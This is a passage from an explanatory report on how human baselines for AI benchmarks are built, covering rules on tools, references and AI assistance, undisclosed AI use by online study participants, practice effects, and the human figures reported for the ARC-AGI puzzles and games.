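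*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) allowed people textbooks but not the web on a test of about 11,500 college-level questions with images, such as diagrams, sheet music and medical scans. The researchers recruited 90 final-year college students, three for each of 30 subjects, and gave each student 30 questions from their own subject. The paper reports human scores of 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6% for the "worst", "medium" and "best" experts. OpenAI's GPT-4V, which answered without textbooks, scored 56.8% on the same 900 questions.

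The textbook rule bars the easiest way to cheat, which is to search for the question online. But a student who owned the right book might still have found the answer in it. Many of the questions came from textbooks, and the people who collected them were advised to prefer questions with answers in a separate document or at the back of the book. The students also had the advantage of answering only in their own subjects, while GPT-4V had to cover all 30. Since nobody took the test without textbooks, the published scores can't show how much the books helped. A harder successor, *MMMU-Pro* (2024), gives only estimates of human performance.

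ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, had people answer some questions with tools and others without. This design comes closer to measuring the effect of access to tools, because the same people work under both conditions. It works only if the two sets of questions are equally hard, or if researchers swap the sets between people. Otherwise, people could score higher with tools just because those questions were easier.

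Experts who took the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, had internet access and answered questions matched to their expertise. SecureBio, the organisation behind it, has a similar test about human pathogens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites SecureBio's finding that a score of 31% on this test is above the median for expert biologists, who also answered questions chosen to suit their fields. The models in the report scored between 48.3% and 61% on the complete test.

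Matching questions to each person's field and allowing internet access should both favour the experts. If a model still scores much higher, those conditions can't explain its lead, and the result is stronger evidence of the model's ability than if the experts had worked from memory on unfamiliar topics. On MMMU, people had access to books and scored higher than the models, so the books could explain part of their lead.

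### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Microsoft reported that an AI system had diagnosed difficult medical cases four times as accurately as physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The test-taker then asks questions and orders medical tests, and a language model with access to the full case supplies the results. A second model grades the final diagnosis.

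The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% with a simple prompt. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, which has o3 play a panel of five doctors with different roles, scored about 80% in one version and 85.5% in its most accurate version.

Nori and colleagues did not allow physicians to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They concede that doctors don't work this way, since they would normally be free to search, read textbooks and care guidelines, or consult colleagues.

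The researchers still had good reasons for the rule. The published cases are online, so a physician could have typed in a few symptoms and found the solution. Some search engines also show summaries written by AI, which might have given hints. And the researchers wanted to measure what the physicians could do without help from AI.

These reasons justify banning open web search better than they justify banning all references. An offline textbook would probably not contain the solution to a case published in the past year. A medical reference like the one in ABIM's trial might also have been acceptable if the researchers had first checked that it didn't contain the cases. MMMU had already made a similar compromise by allowing textbooks but not the internet.

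The rule was at least not one-sided, because the published prompt for the ordinary models offered no search tool either. The models' training data might have included the cases, however. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden while they developed MAI-DxO, and most of these had appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems did about as well on these cases as on the older ones, or slightly better. This is good evidence that they hadn't just memorised the solutions, but it doesn't show how much they had learned from medical textbooks, so someone who accepts the memorisation argument would still object.

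References alone would probably not have closed the gap. In the studies above, the largest gain for physicians was about 21 points, for those who received the right drug label. Adding 21 points to the physicians' 19.9% gives about 41%, roughly half of MAI-DxO's score. This estimate is crude because the studies used very different tasks. Looking things up might help more with rare diseases, which few generalists have seen. The physicians also had no time limit on a case, but they spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each, and the researchers had asked them to complete as many as they could.

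The choice of physicians may matter as much as the ban on references. All were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. Each worked alone, while MAI-DxO used a simulated panel. The paper discusses whether the right comparison is with a single physician or with a hospital's whole team.

To find out how much the rule hurt the physicians' performance, researchers could randomly assign generalists to work with or without an offline reference on cases too new to appear in it. A third group could have the reference and a specialist to call. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the reference helped, and the third group's conditions would be closest to how a hospital handles a patient whom nobody can diagnose.

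## Calculators, code and AI assistants

A tax handbook supplies a fact, such as the rate on a certain kind of income, but the bookkeeper still has to apply it. Tax software also applies the rate and adds up the return. If people use such a tool in a test, part of their score reflects what the tool did. This is a problem when the test was meant to measure a step that the tool performs.

Some tools do both. A search engine can find the tax rate, but it can also find a worked answer to the same question. An AI assistant can do anything from explaining a term to answering the whole question.

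### One problem with three tools

Suppose a test asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 6 nor 15. There are 166 multiples of 6 and 66 multiples of 15, but both groups include the 33 multiples of 30. So 166 + 66 − 33 = 199 numbers are divisible by 6 or 15, which leaves 801 that are divisible by neither.

Someone who works by hand can understand all this and still get the answer wrong by making a division error. A calculator prevents most such errors, but the person still has to notice the double counting. With code, they don't have to notice it, because a three-line program can check all 1,000 numbers one by one. The problem then measures whether the person can turn a question into a program. With a search engine, the person might find the general method or this exact problem with its answer, so the test partly measures search skill.

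Models gain from code in the same way. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, when it could run Python code. Contestants cannot run code, and measuring how much it helped the model would require the same model's score without it.

### Arithmetic by hand in the MATH dataset

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. For a rough human comparison, they gave six university students one hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems and required them to do all calculations by hand.

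A student who didn't like mathematics solved 8 of 20 problems, and one who was ambivalent about it solved 13. Two who liked mathematics solved 14 and 15. A student with a strong competition record and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each solved 18. Both of the medallist's mistakes were small arithmetic errors, so a calculator might have raised that score from 90% to 100%.

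The researchers wanted to measure problem solving, which they contrasted with routine calculation, so arithmetic is an auxiliary demand. The medallist's score of 90% therefore understates how well they solve problems. A calculator would probably have been less help to the student who got 8 answers right, if that student often didn't know how to start.

The rule was still reasonable in 2021. The language models in the study had no calculator either, and they scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, so a few arithmetic mistakes by people couldn't have changed the conclusion. Such mistakes would matter much more in a comparison with a model that scored 95%, which would beat the medallist, but perhaps only because it made fewer arithmetic mistakes.

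### LongReasonArena: tools allowed, full solutions by code forbidden

*LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can carry out a long procedure without losing track. It uses programming exercises, but test-takers must give the program's output instead of writing the program. In one exercise, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The researchers got the correct answers by running code, so anyone who ran the same code would get them without any long reasoning.

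Seven computer science students volunteered for the human baseline. They could search for solutions and use computational tools, but were asked not to "directly execute code to solve the problem as a whole". They got 75% right on 20 random questions from the easiest of three levels and took an average of four minutes per question.

On all of that level, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 84.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.1%. The students' score is between the two, but 20 questions are too few to rank the students against the models. If 75% means 15 correct answers out of 20, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, a range that includes both models' scores.

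The students probably found shortcuts or let their tools do some of the work instead of carrying out the procedures step by step. On a typical question at this level, the solution program executes about 1,200 lines of code, so a person would have to work through five lines per second to follow it in four minutes. In the exercise with two numbers, for example, the test-taker has to check repeatedly whether a certain number is in the list. A person can do this with the "find" function of a text editor, but the model QwQ often failed at it.

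The models had to work everything out in a single written reply, so the difference in tools favours the students. Their 75% is a fair estimate of what trained people can do at a desk with a computer, but it doesn't show that people are better than Claude Opus 4.5 at keeping track of a long chain of reasoning. The words "as a whole" also leave it unclear whether a student could run code for half of a problem, and students may have read the rule differently.

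### Whether a human baseline may include AI

Many people now use AI assistants at work, so a researcher has to decide whether people in a human baseline may use one too. That decision depends on what the researcher wants to claim from the comparison.

| Who takes the test | What they can use | What a comparison with the model can show |
|---|---|---|
| An unaided person | At most pencil and paper | Whether the model has more of some ability than people do |
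| A person with ordinary tools | A calculator, professional software and web search without AI | Whether the model does a task better than people could before they had AI |
| A person with a model | The same tools and an AI assistant | Whether the model alone does better than people who have AI help |

The case for letting human participants use AI is strongest when the claim is about a job where people already use it every day, because a ban would make them work in a way they are no longer used to.

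The main objection is that the human score then includes the model's work. Suppose the bookkeepers from the first section can see the model's answers to the tax test, 74 of which are right and 26 wrong. Someone who accepts every answer scores 74% and ties with the model, whatever they know about tax. Someone who corrects 10 of the wrong answers but changes 4 right ones to wrong ones scores 80%. A newspaper could report that bookkeepers beat the model by 6 points, although the model supplied most of their correct answers. Someone who corrects 5 answers and gets 9 wrong that the model had right scores 70%, which is lower than if they had accepted every answer.

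A baseline with AI help also goes out of date. Unaided human scores from 2023 are still informative in 2026, but scores from people who had 2023 assistants are a poor guide to how people perform with today's assistants.

Comparing people who have ordinary tools with people who also have a model shows what the model adds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to do practical biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks. The difference was not significant, though the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

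Models at the time already outscored experts on written biology tests, so a model's score poorly predicts how well people will do with its help. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and newer models might help more.

### Three baselines with AI help

In PaperBench, the test of reproducing machine-learning research described earlier, Starace and colleagues let people use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so those who were ahead of OpenAI's o1 after 48 hours could have had AI help. Their lead is good evidence that people with the tools of the time could do better than o1 on its own, but weaker evidence that they would have done so without assistants, because the score doesn't show how much the assistants contributed.

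The people in *AppSci-Bench* could use Claude Code. Their scores on each task correlated with the AI agent's at about 0.81. This may be because some tasks are harder for everyone, or partly because an AI model was doing much of the people's programming. Testing a group of people without AI could help to separate these explanations.

*SciΠvot* (2026) gave AI a smaller role. Thirteen PhD students and postdoctoral researchers read the records of research projects they didn't know and chose between two plans for each. An AI assistant could explain the record and the differences between the plans, but the researcher made the final choice. The researchers chose correctly in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%), where guessing would give 50%.

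This assistant is meant to supply facts and leave the judgement to the person, but explaining how two plans differ can easily suggest which one is better. The researchers could check for this by having the assistant choose a plan in every case. If people's choices agreed with the assistant's even when it was wrong, the 73.4% would partly measure the assistant's judgement.

### How researchers keep AI out

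A ban on AI is only useful if people follow it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with biologists on three tasks that required writing code. The biologists had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. The researchers told them not to use AI. To check, they used the screenshot feature of Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, and compared the submissions by hand with answers that AI models had produced.

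Screenshots can show a chatbot open on the computer but not on a phone beside it, while the comparison can catch copied text wherever it came from. Someone who asked a chatbot for an idea on a phone and then wrote the code alone would probably pass both checks.

ABC-Bench also shows that people can be at a disadvantage even when they have the same tools as the AI agents. On their best task, the biologists averaged 33%, while every model scored at least 70%, although several models refused many of the questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally do some of this work with dedicated design software or by hand, not by writing a program. They required participants to have two years of programming experience but still found coding errors in several submissions. They recommend letting people use their usual tools, even if these differ from the agents' tools. For a claim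 about biological skill, this would be a better match than giving both sides the same programming tools.

Hong and colleagues had much more control, because their participants worked on site in four-hour sessions, using the study's laptops and phones. Network and device firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Many people would not think of reading these summaries as using AI, so a researcher who only asks participants to avoid chatbots may still be testing people with AI help.

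The firewalls also blocked email and messaging apps, and participants could read online forums but not post on them, because anyone they contacted might have asked a chatbot. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI to help with the study. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Few human baseline studies would have the resources for this level of control, which took 39 supervised sessions.

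### AI use that participants don't report

Researchers who recruit people online usually can't see what else is on their screens. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) warned about this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. The sample was very small, and people are especially likely to use a chatbot when asked to summarise a text.

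In a later, larger study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 28% of workers used AI for the same kind of task when nothing discouraged it. The share fell to about 16% when the researchers asked people not to use AI and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking people afterwards was unreliable, because only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

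These figures are more than three years old, and newer ones vary widely between websites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded typing and pasting during a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They found signs of AI use in over 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk but under 10% on Prolific, though they could not confirm who had used AI. They found no signs of it among 50 Prolific participants who were asked to avoid it, but the rate there was already so low that this could be chance.

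The best recent estimate of how often online study participants use AI assistants comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they did so in only 1% of their submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, since most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

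A simple formula shows how much this could change a human baseline:

observed score = (1 − s) × U + s × A

Here s is the share of answers that come from AI, U is people's unaided accuracy and A is the accuracy of the AI answers. Suppose U is 45% and A is 90%. If 1% of answers come from AI, the observed score is 45.5%, which hardly matters. The score rises to 60% if a third of answers come from AI, and to 81% if 80% do. In the last case, a model that scored 70% would seem worse than people, although it scored 25 points higher than people working alone.

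An average of 1% can also be misleading for a small study, because a few people account for most of the AI use. With 20 participants, one person who used AI for every answer would raise the baseline score in this example by about 2 points.

Human baselines may be at higher risk of AI use than the average study. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common in studies that took longer or paid more, and baselines for hard benchmarks often do both. Prolific's detector for AI answers also covers only open-ended questions, while about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Workers also risk little by ignoring a ban. In all 60 cases where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the researchers could see a payment decision, the workers who had used it were still paid.

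Researchers running a multiple-choice benchmark could check for AI use by giving the same questions to popular chatbots and looking at their wrong answers. Participants who repeatedly choose the same unusual wrong options as a chatbot may have used it. The check would miss people who used AI only on questions it got right, even though those correct answers are the ones that raise a human baseline.

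## Practice and familiarity with the task and answer format

Two people with the same time, books and tools can still get different scores because one of them has taken this kind of test before. That earlier experience can take several forms, which raise scores for different reasons.

Suppose a test asks for the next number in the series 4, 9, 25, 49, 121. These are the squares of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, so the answer is 13 squared, or 169. Test-takers answer by crossing out the digits 1, 6 and 9 in a printed row of the digits 0 to 9.

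In this example, subject knowledge means knowing what primes and squares are, and format familiarity means knowing what the row of digits is for. Someone unfamiliar with the format might work out 169 but write it in the margin and get no mark. Practice on similar items gives people habits that work on many series, such as looking for squares when the differences between the numbers show no pattern. Exposure to the exact item is different from practice, because someone who saw this series last week can cross out 1, 6 and 9 without knowing what a prime is.

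A researcher can separate some of these kinds of familiarity by changing the puzzle. In the series 8, 27, 125, 343, 1331, which uses cubes, remembering the original answer doesn't help, but habits from solving similar puzzles still do. If people write the answer in an ordinary box, knowing about the row of digits no longer helps.

### How much people gain when they take a test again

Psychologists have measured practice effects mostly by giving people an ability test twice. Because tests use different scales, they report a standardised effect size, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread:

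d = (average second score − average first score) / standard deviation

If the average rises from 60% to 65% on a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, d is 0.25.

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an adjusted average gain of 0.26 standard deviations when people retook a test. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, that is about 4 points, enough to move an average person ahead of about 60% of first-time test takers. Gains were larger when people were also coached and when the second test was identical to the first.

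*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), a later meta-analysis, covered 122 studies and 153,185 people, some of whom took a test four times, and found that scores stopped rising after the third sitting. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) reports that four meta-analyses, including this one and the earlier one, put the gain from the first test to the second between 0.23 and 0.42.

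Single studies can fall well outside that range. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times and found a gain of about 10 IQ points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, with each retest. Gains were largest on memory tests and smallest on creativity tests. So 0.26 is only a reasonable first guess for an unfamiliar benchmark.

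*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review by Sommer and Arendasy (2025), divides preparation into kinds that roughly match those in the number puzzle. The last column converts the review's ranges into percentage points for a test with a standard deviation of 20.

| What people had beforehand | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| An introduction to the format only | Negligible | About 0 |
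| Practice on sample questions | 0.22 to 0.40 | 4 to 8 |
| Coaching by an instructor | 0.33 to 0.64 | 7 to 13 |
| An earlier sitting with different questions | 0.22 to 0.23 | 4 to 5 |
| An earlier sitting with the same questions | 0.37 to 0.42 | 7 to 8 |

The last two rows suggest that people gain 3 or 4 points more from having seen the same questions before than from having seen similar ones. However, the gain is often almost as large as with identical questions when the new ones differ only on the surface, such as when the characters in a puzzle are renamed.

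The result in the first row may not hold for less familiar formats. Most people who take an ability test have seen multiple-choice questions at school, so an introduction to the format teaches them little. An AI benchmark may ask people to paint a grid cell by cell or type commands into a terminal, and an introduction could easily help them more with those tasks.

Practice effects of this size can reverse a comparison. If people average 60% on their first attempt at a benchmark and a model scores 64%, an average practice effect of 0.26 would raise the human score to about 65%.

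Whether the second human score is a better measure of ability than the first depends on why it rose. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, discuss three possible causes. People may have become more able, which the researchers think unlikely after a single retest. They may be less anxious and more used to the material and answer format, which would make the second score more accurate. Or they may have picked up tricks and remembered answers that work only on this test, which would make it less accurate. A researcher who sees only the two averages can't tell the second cause from the third.

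Practice may also help some people more than others. Sommer and Arendasy report that more able test-takers gain more from it. They favour the explanation that people refine their methods mainly on questions they find fairly easy, when they have attention to spare, and that able people meet more of those. Pallentin and colleagues, however, found that people's overall scores improved at about the same rate whatever level they started from. If Sommer and Arendasy's result is right, practice would raise a baseline set by experts more than one set by ordinary adults.

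Practice makes people faster as well as more accurate. On tests of mental speed, response times kept falling over four sittings, with no sign of levelling off. A few warm-up questions could therefore matter more on a speeded test, or when the baseline measures time, than on a test that people take at their own pace.

### What counts as practice for a model

A model gets its practice in training, where it may have processed thousands of similar questions, or the questions themselves.

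The ARC-AGI puzzles show how hard this is to establish from outside. François Chollet introduced them in 2019 to test how well people and machines handle problems they haven't seen before. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People see colours, while a model usually receives the grids as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta.

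In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number meant which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Its training data evidently included ARC data.

This is like knowing about the row of digits in the number puzzle. It shows that the model is familiar with the format, but knowing the names of the colours probably doesn't help much with finding a rule. It doesn't show that the model had seen the private test tasks. A developer could properly train a model on the public training tasks, because the benchmark's makers provide them partly for that purpose.

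A developer can also train a model more extensively by having it write and solve new puzzles in the same style, checking the solutions automatically and training it on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this could cover the possible puzzles so densely that few test tasks would be unlike anything in training. A person would have to spend a lifetime on nothing but ARC puzzles to get equivalent practice. The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, "either incidentally or intentionally", but the colour code is the only direct evidence it gives.

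A model can also benefit from its engineers' practice, for instance when someone who has played a game writes a harness suited to it. People have years of experience with jigsaws, tiled floors and video games before they see their first ARC task.

### Little practice for people, a lot for the model

In several well-known comparisons, the model had trained on the task at length and the people had been introduced to it that day.

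*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports how much two people practised before sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Telling the categories apart takes some study, since they include more than a hundred breeds of dog. One person practised on 500 images and then made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 test images. The other practised on 100 and made errors on 12.0% of a smaller set of 258. GoogLeNet, the best network of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the first person's test images. Using the first person as the human baseline puts people slightly ahead of the network, while using the second puts them well behind. With only one person at each level of practice, the difference between them may be due as much to talent or patience as to the extra 400 practice images.

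*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Online workers learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, while models had hundreds of thousands of training examples for some of the tasks. The workers averaged 87.1, ahead of the best model's 83.9, and the paper called this a conservative estimate of human performance. The mismatch in practice made it safer to conclude that people were ahead, because they scored higher despite having fewer examples. Once later models had passed 87.1, the human score became much less useful, since nobody knew what people would have scored after a week of practice.

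Atari video games are the most lopsided case. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) compared a program called DQN with a professional games tester in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The tester practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on the equivalent of about 38 days of play per game. Other researchers then adopted the tester's results as the standard human baseline, using the formula

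human-normalised score = 100% × (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

so that 0% is random button-pressing and 100% is the tester.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls the usual human baseline, a tester's scores, a beginner's baseline. It put human world records into the formula used to compare programs with the tester and got a median of about 4,400% over 58 games. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200%, so it played far better than the tester but far worse than the record holders. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also calls claims of superhuman performance based on the usual baseline misleading, and recommends adding world records.

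World records aren't a matched condition either. They come from the best of many players, some with years of practice, and a record attempt can last much longer than the five minutes the tester had per game. The record is the right figure for testing the claim that a program is better than any human. To test whether it learns as fast as a human, the researcher should compare scores after the same amount of play instead of using the record or the tester's score. After two hours, DQN would have played most of these games very badly.

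### H-ARC: one tutorial, five puzzles

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of untrained people on the original ARC puzzles. An earlier study found human accuracy of 83.8%, but on only 40 of the 400 public training tasks. *H-ARC* collected answers from 1,729 people on Mechanical Turk, covering all 400 training tasks and all 400 public evaluation tasks, with an average of 10 to 12 people per task. Both sets were new to the participants, as the names "training" and "evaluation" refer to how the sets are used with models.

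People produced each answer in an on-screen editor, where they set the height and width of the output grid and coloured its cells one at a time or in groups. The editor had tools for copying, filling an area and undoing a step. Output grids in the evaluation set averaged 235 cells, and one wrong cell made the whole answer wrong, so a person could understand the rule and still fail.

Before the test, the researchers had participants watch an animated demonstration on one fairly simple task, solve that task themselves, and pass a quiz on the instructions, which they could retake as often as they needed. This tutorial taught them to use the editor while giving them practice on only one puzzle. The test had just five randomly chosen tasks (ten for some early participants), so participants had little room to improve along the way.

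Individual tasks had no time limit. Each person had three attempts at each task and learned only whether an answer was right or wrong. They received $10, with a possible $1 bonus.

| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% (57.6–61.5%) | 47.8% (41.6–54.6%) |
| Two | 72.6% (69.7–73.7%) | 60.2% (52.4–65.4%) |
| Three | 76.2% (73.3–77.2%) | 64.2% (55.9–68.9%) |

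The ranges account for people who gave up. Of the 946 people who started on evaluation tasks, 242 didn't finish, compared with 90 of 783 on the training tasks. The low end is calculated as if they would have failed every remaining task, and the high end as if they would have solved every one. LeGris and colleagues regard both assumptions as unrealistic.

A second attempt raised average scores by more than 12 points on both sets. Some people presumably used it to fix a slip in the editor, which is a problem with the format, and others to try a different rule after failing at what the test is meant to measure. The averages don't show how much each use contributed. About a tenth of the wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen, usually the test input, which looks more like giving up or misunderstanding the task than faulty reasoning.

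LeGris and colleagues interpret the large gain as a sign that people correct themselves better than machines do. A system built on GPT-4o improved only from 38.5% to 42.0% with a second attempt. But the system wrote about 8,000 programs and submitted the most common outputs, so its second answer seems to have been the second most common output, not a response to being told that the first was wrong. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well GPT-4o can learn from feedback.

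The study lowered the estimate of human performance on the training tasks from 83.8% to 76.2%. Researchers were scoring models on the evaluation tasks, which are harder for people, so anyone who compared those scores with the old 83.8% set the human baseline almost 20 points too high.

Counting every task that at least one person solved gives a much higher human figure from the same data, 790 of 800 tasks, or 98.8%. LeGris and colleagues see this as evidence of what people can do in principle, and the averages as evidence of what a paid online worker typically does at that rate of pay. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, mention a third kind of figure, from two individuals who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks.

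The gap between these human scores mattered in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a separate hidden set, or 88% with much more computing power. Both scores are above the average online worker's on the public evaluation tasks and below those of the two private testers. The task sets differ, so this ranking is only approximate, but there was no single "human level" for o3 to pass.

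### ARC-AGI-2 and "humans solve 100%"

For the second version of the benchmark, Chollet and colleagues themselves tested 407 members of the public in a conference room, where each worked alone at a computer for 90 minutes. Participants took a short tutorial on the interface and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task they solved. Their occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles weren't clearly related to their scores, which suggests that familiarity with puzzles wasn't a great advantage.

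The 407 people took part in 515 sessions, so some must have come back, and they can't have been as new to the format the second time. The paper doesn't report their scores separately, but a practice effect of average size among a minority of participants would change the overall result very little.

Chollet and colleagues report several success rates, and each has a different denominator.

| Figure | What it counts |
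|---|---|
| 62% | Attempts at any test grid during the sessions, including tasks that the researchers later dropped |
| 66% | Attempts at test grids in the tasks they kept |
| 75% | Attempts at the tasks they kept, aggregated task by task |
| 100% | Tasks in the test sets that at least two people solved |

The 100% figure means that each task can be solved by at least some ordinary people, not that any one person solved them all. Broken or unsolvable questions would make models look worse than they are. The figure had to be 100%, because the researchers dropped tasks that too few people could solve.

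The two meanings can give very different figures. Suppose each of ten people independently has a 40% chance of solving a task. The chance that none succeeds is 0.6^10, or 0.6%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.4 × 0.6^9, or 4.0%, so at least two succeed about 95% of the time. A researcher who started with 100 such tasks and kept those that at least two people solved would keep about 95. The researcher could then truthfully say that humans solve 100% of the benchmark, although the typical person solves about 40%.

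A model that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 would therefore be close to the average human attempt, not 30 points below it. A score of 100% is a fair target only for the claim that a system can do whatever at least some ordinary people can do.

### ARC-AGI-3: the first time only

The third version replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. Players aren't told the goal or the rules and have to discover both by trying things. The first two versions had to limit the effect of practice, but in the third, a player who has practised a game can no longer take the test, because it measures the ability to work out an unfamiliar game.

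The ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They received no task-specific instructions, and each had one attempt at each game. They could restart their current level but couldn't return to one they had finished. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30. The first level of every game is deliberately easy, so that players learn the controls by using them. The model also gets this level, which serves as a tutorial.

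The scoring depends on first contact. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they needed and takes roughly the middle one as the human baseline. The model's score for the level is

score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. Suppose the human baseline is 30 actions, of which 18 went on finding out what the controls did. A model that meets the level for the first time and needs 60 actions scores 25%. One that had trained on the game could go straight to the solution in 12 actions and collect the maximum, without having explored anything.

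For this reason, the foundation keeps most of the games private and makes them different in kind from the public ones. It also tries to keep systems prepared specially for the benchmark off its official leaderboard. It compares the remaining models to a person walking into the testing centre with no prior knowledge of ARC-AGI-3.

The comparison isn't quite exact, because people gained practice during the session. They played about nine games on average. The ninth was new to them, but by then they knew that the first level would be easy, that later levels would combine what they had learned in earlier ones, and that clicking on things was safe. A model that starts every game with a fresh prompt doesn't get this practice, though training on the public games could have provided it. The foundation could measure this advantage with data it already has, by comparing people's results on the first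 game of a session with their results on later ones.

"Humans can solve 100% of the environments" again means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. For many games, six or more did. If fewer than two finished a game, the foundation sent it back to its developer, who could watch recordings to see where people got stuck and then revise it. The games were therefore adjusted to suit people but not models. The baseline action counts, like METR's task times, also describe only people who succeeded, because someone who never finished a level has no count for it.

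The baseline can still serve its purpose if readers know what it measures. *VISTA* (2026), a later study that uses these games, describes the figure as a reference for "first-time human play". This is more accurate than "human level" because the same people would need far fewer actions on a second try.

### How much practice to allow

The case for giving people practice is that understanding the format is an auxiliary demand, separate from the ability being tested. Someone who crosses out the wrong digits, or can't find the button that resizes a grid, loses marks for reasons the researcher didn't intend to measure. Models have often learned the format thoroughly in training, as Gemini 3 had learned the colour code. Comparing them with people who have had no practice would then treat a difference in familiarity as a difference in ability.

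However, practice can undermine a test meant to measure how well people or models handle new problems. Sommer and Arendasy conclude that practice improves only skills specific to the test, not broader abilities. A person who has done 500 ARC puzzles will score higher on the next one without being any better at handling new problems. If the same is true of a model trained on a million of them, letting both practice will produce high scores that no longer measure that ability.

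The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of practice, so a researcher can often satisfy both. People can learn the interface on tasks that are too easy to teach them much else. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which uses simpler puzzles in the ARC format, began each session with two extremely simple tasks and allowed unlimited attempts at them. H-ARC used its single tutorial in much the same way. Even a trivial example shows people a little about what sort of rule to expect, but that seems worth accepting in order to know that their wrong answers don't come from trouble with the interface.

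Familiarity with the format can't be separated from practice on the task in ARC-AGI-3, because finding out what the buttons do is part of the problem. The two also can't be separated for a model whose developer has already trained it on both. Researchers can still keep the test questions private and make them differ from the public ones in more than surface details.

A claim about a job usually concerns familiar work, so a person without practice is the wrong comparison. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own software that METR's staff had also fixed. The contractors were skilled programmers, but they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Most of that difference presumably comes from the maintainers knowing where things are in the code and why they were built that way.

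METR's time horizons are based mainly on people who, like the contractors, were new to the task. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times were the same elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. A model working on unfamiliar code is in the same position as a contractor, so the contractor's time is the better comparison for a claim about skill. But a manager considering whether to give a maintainer's work to a model needs to know the maintainer's time.

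## When one side gets more instructions or examples

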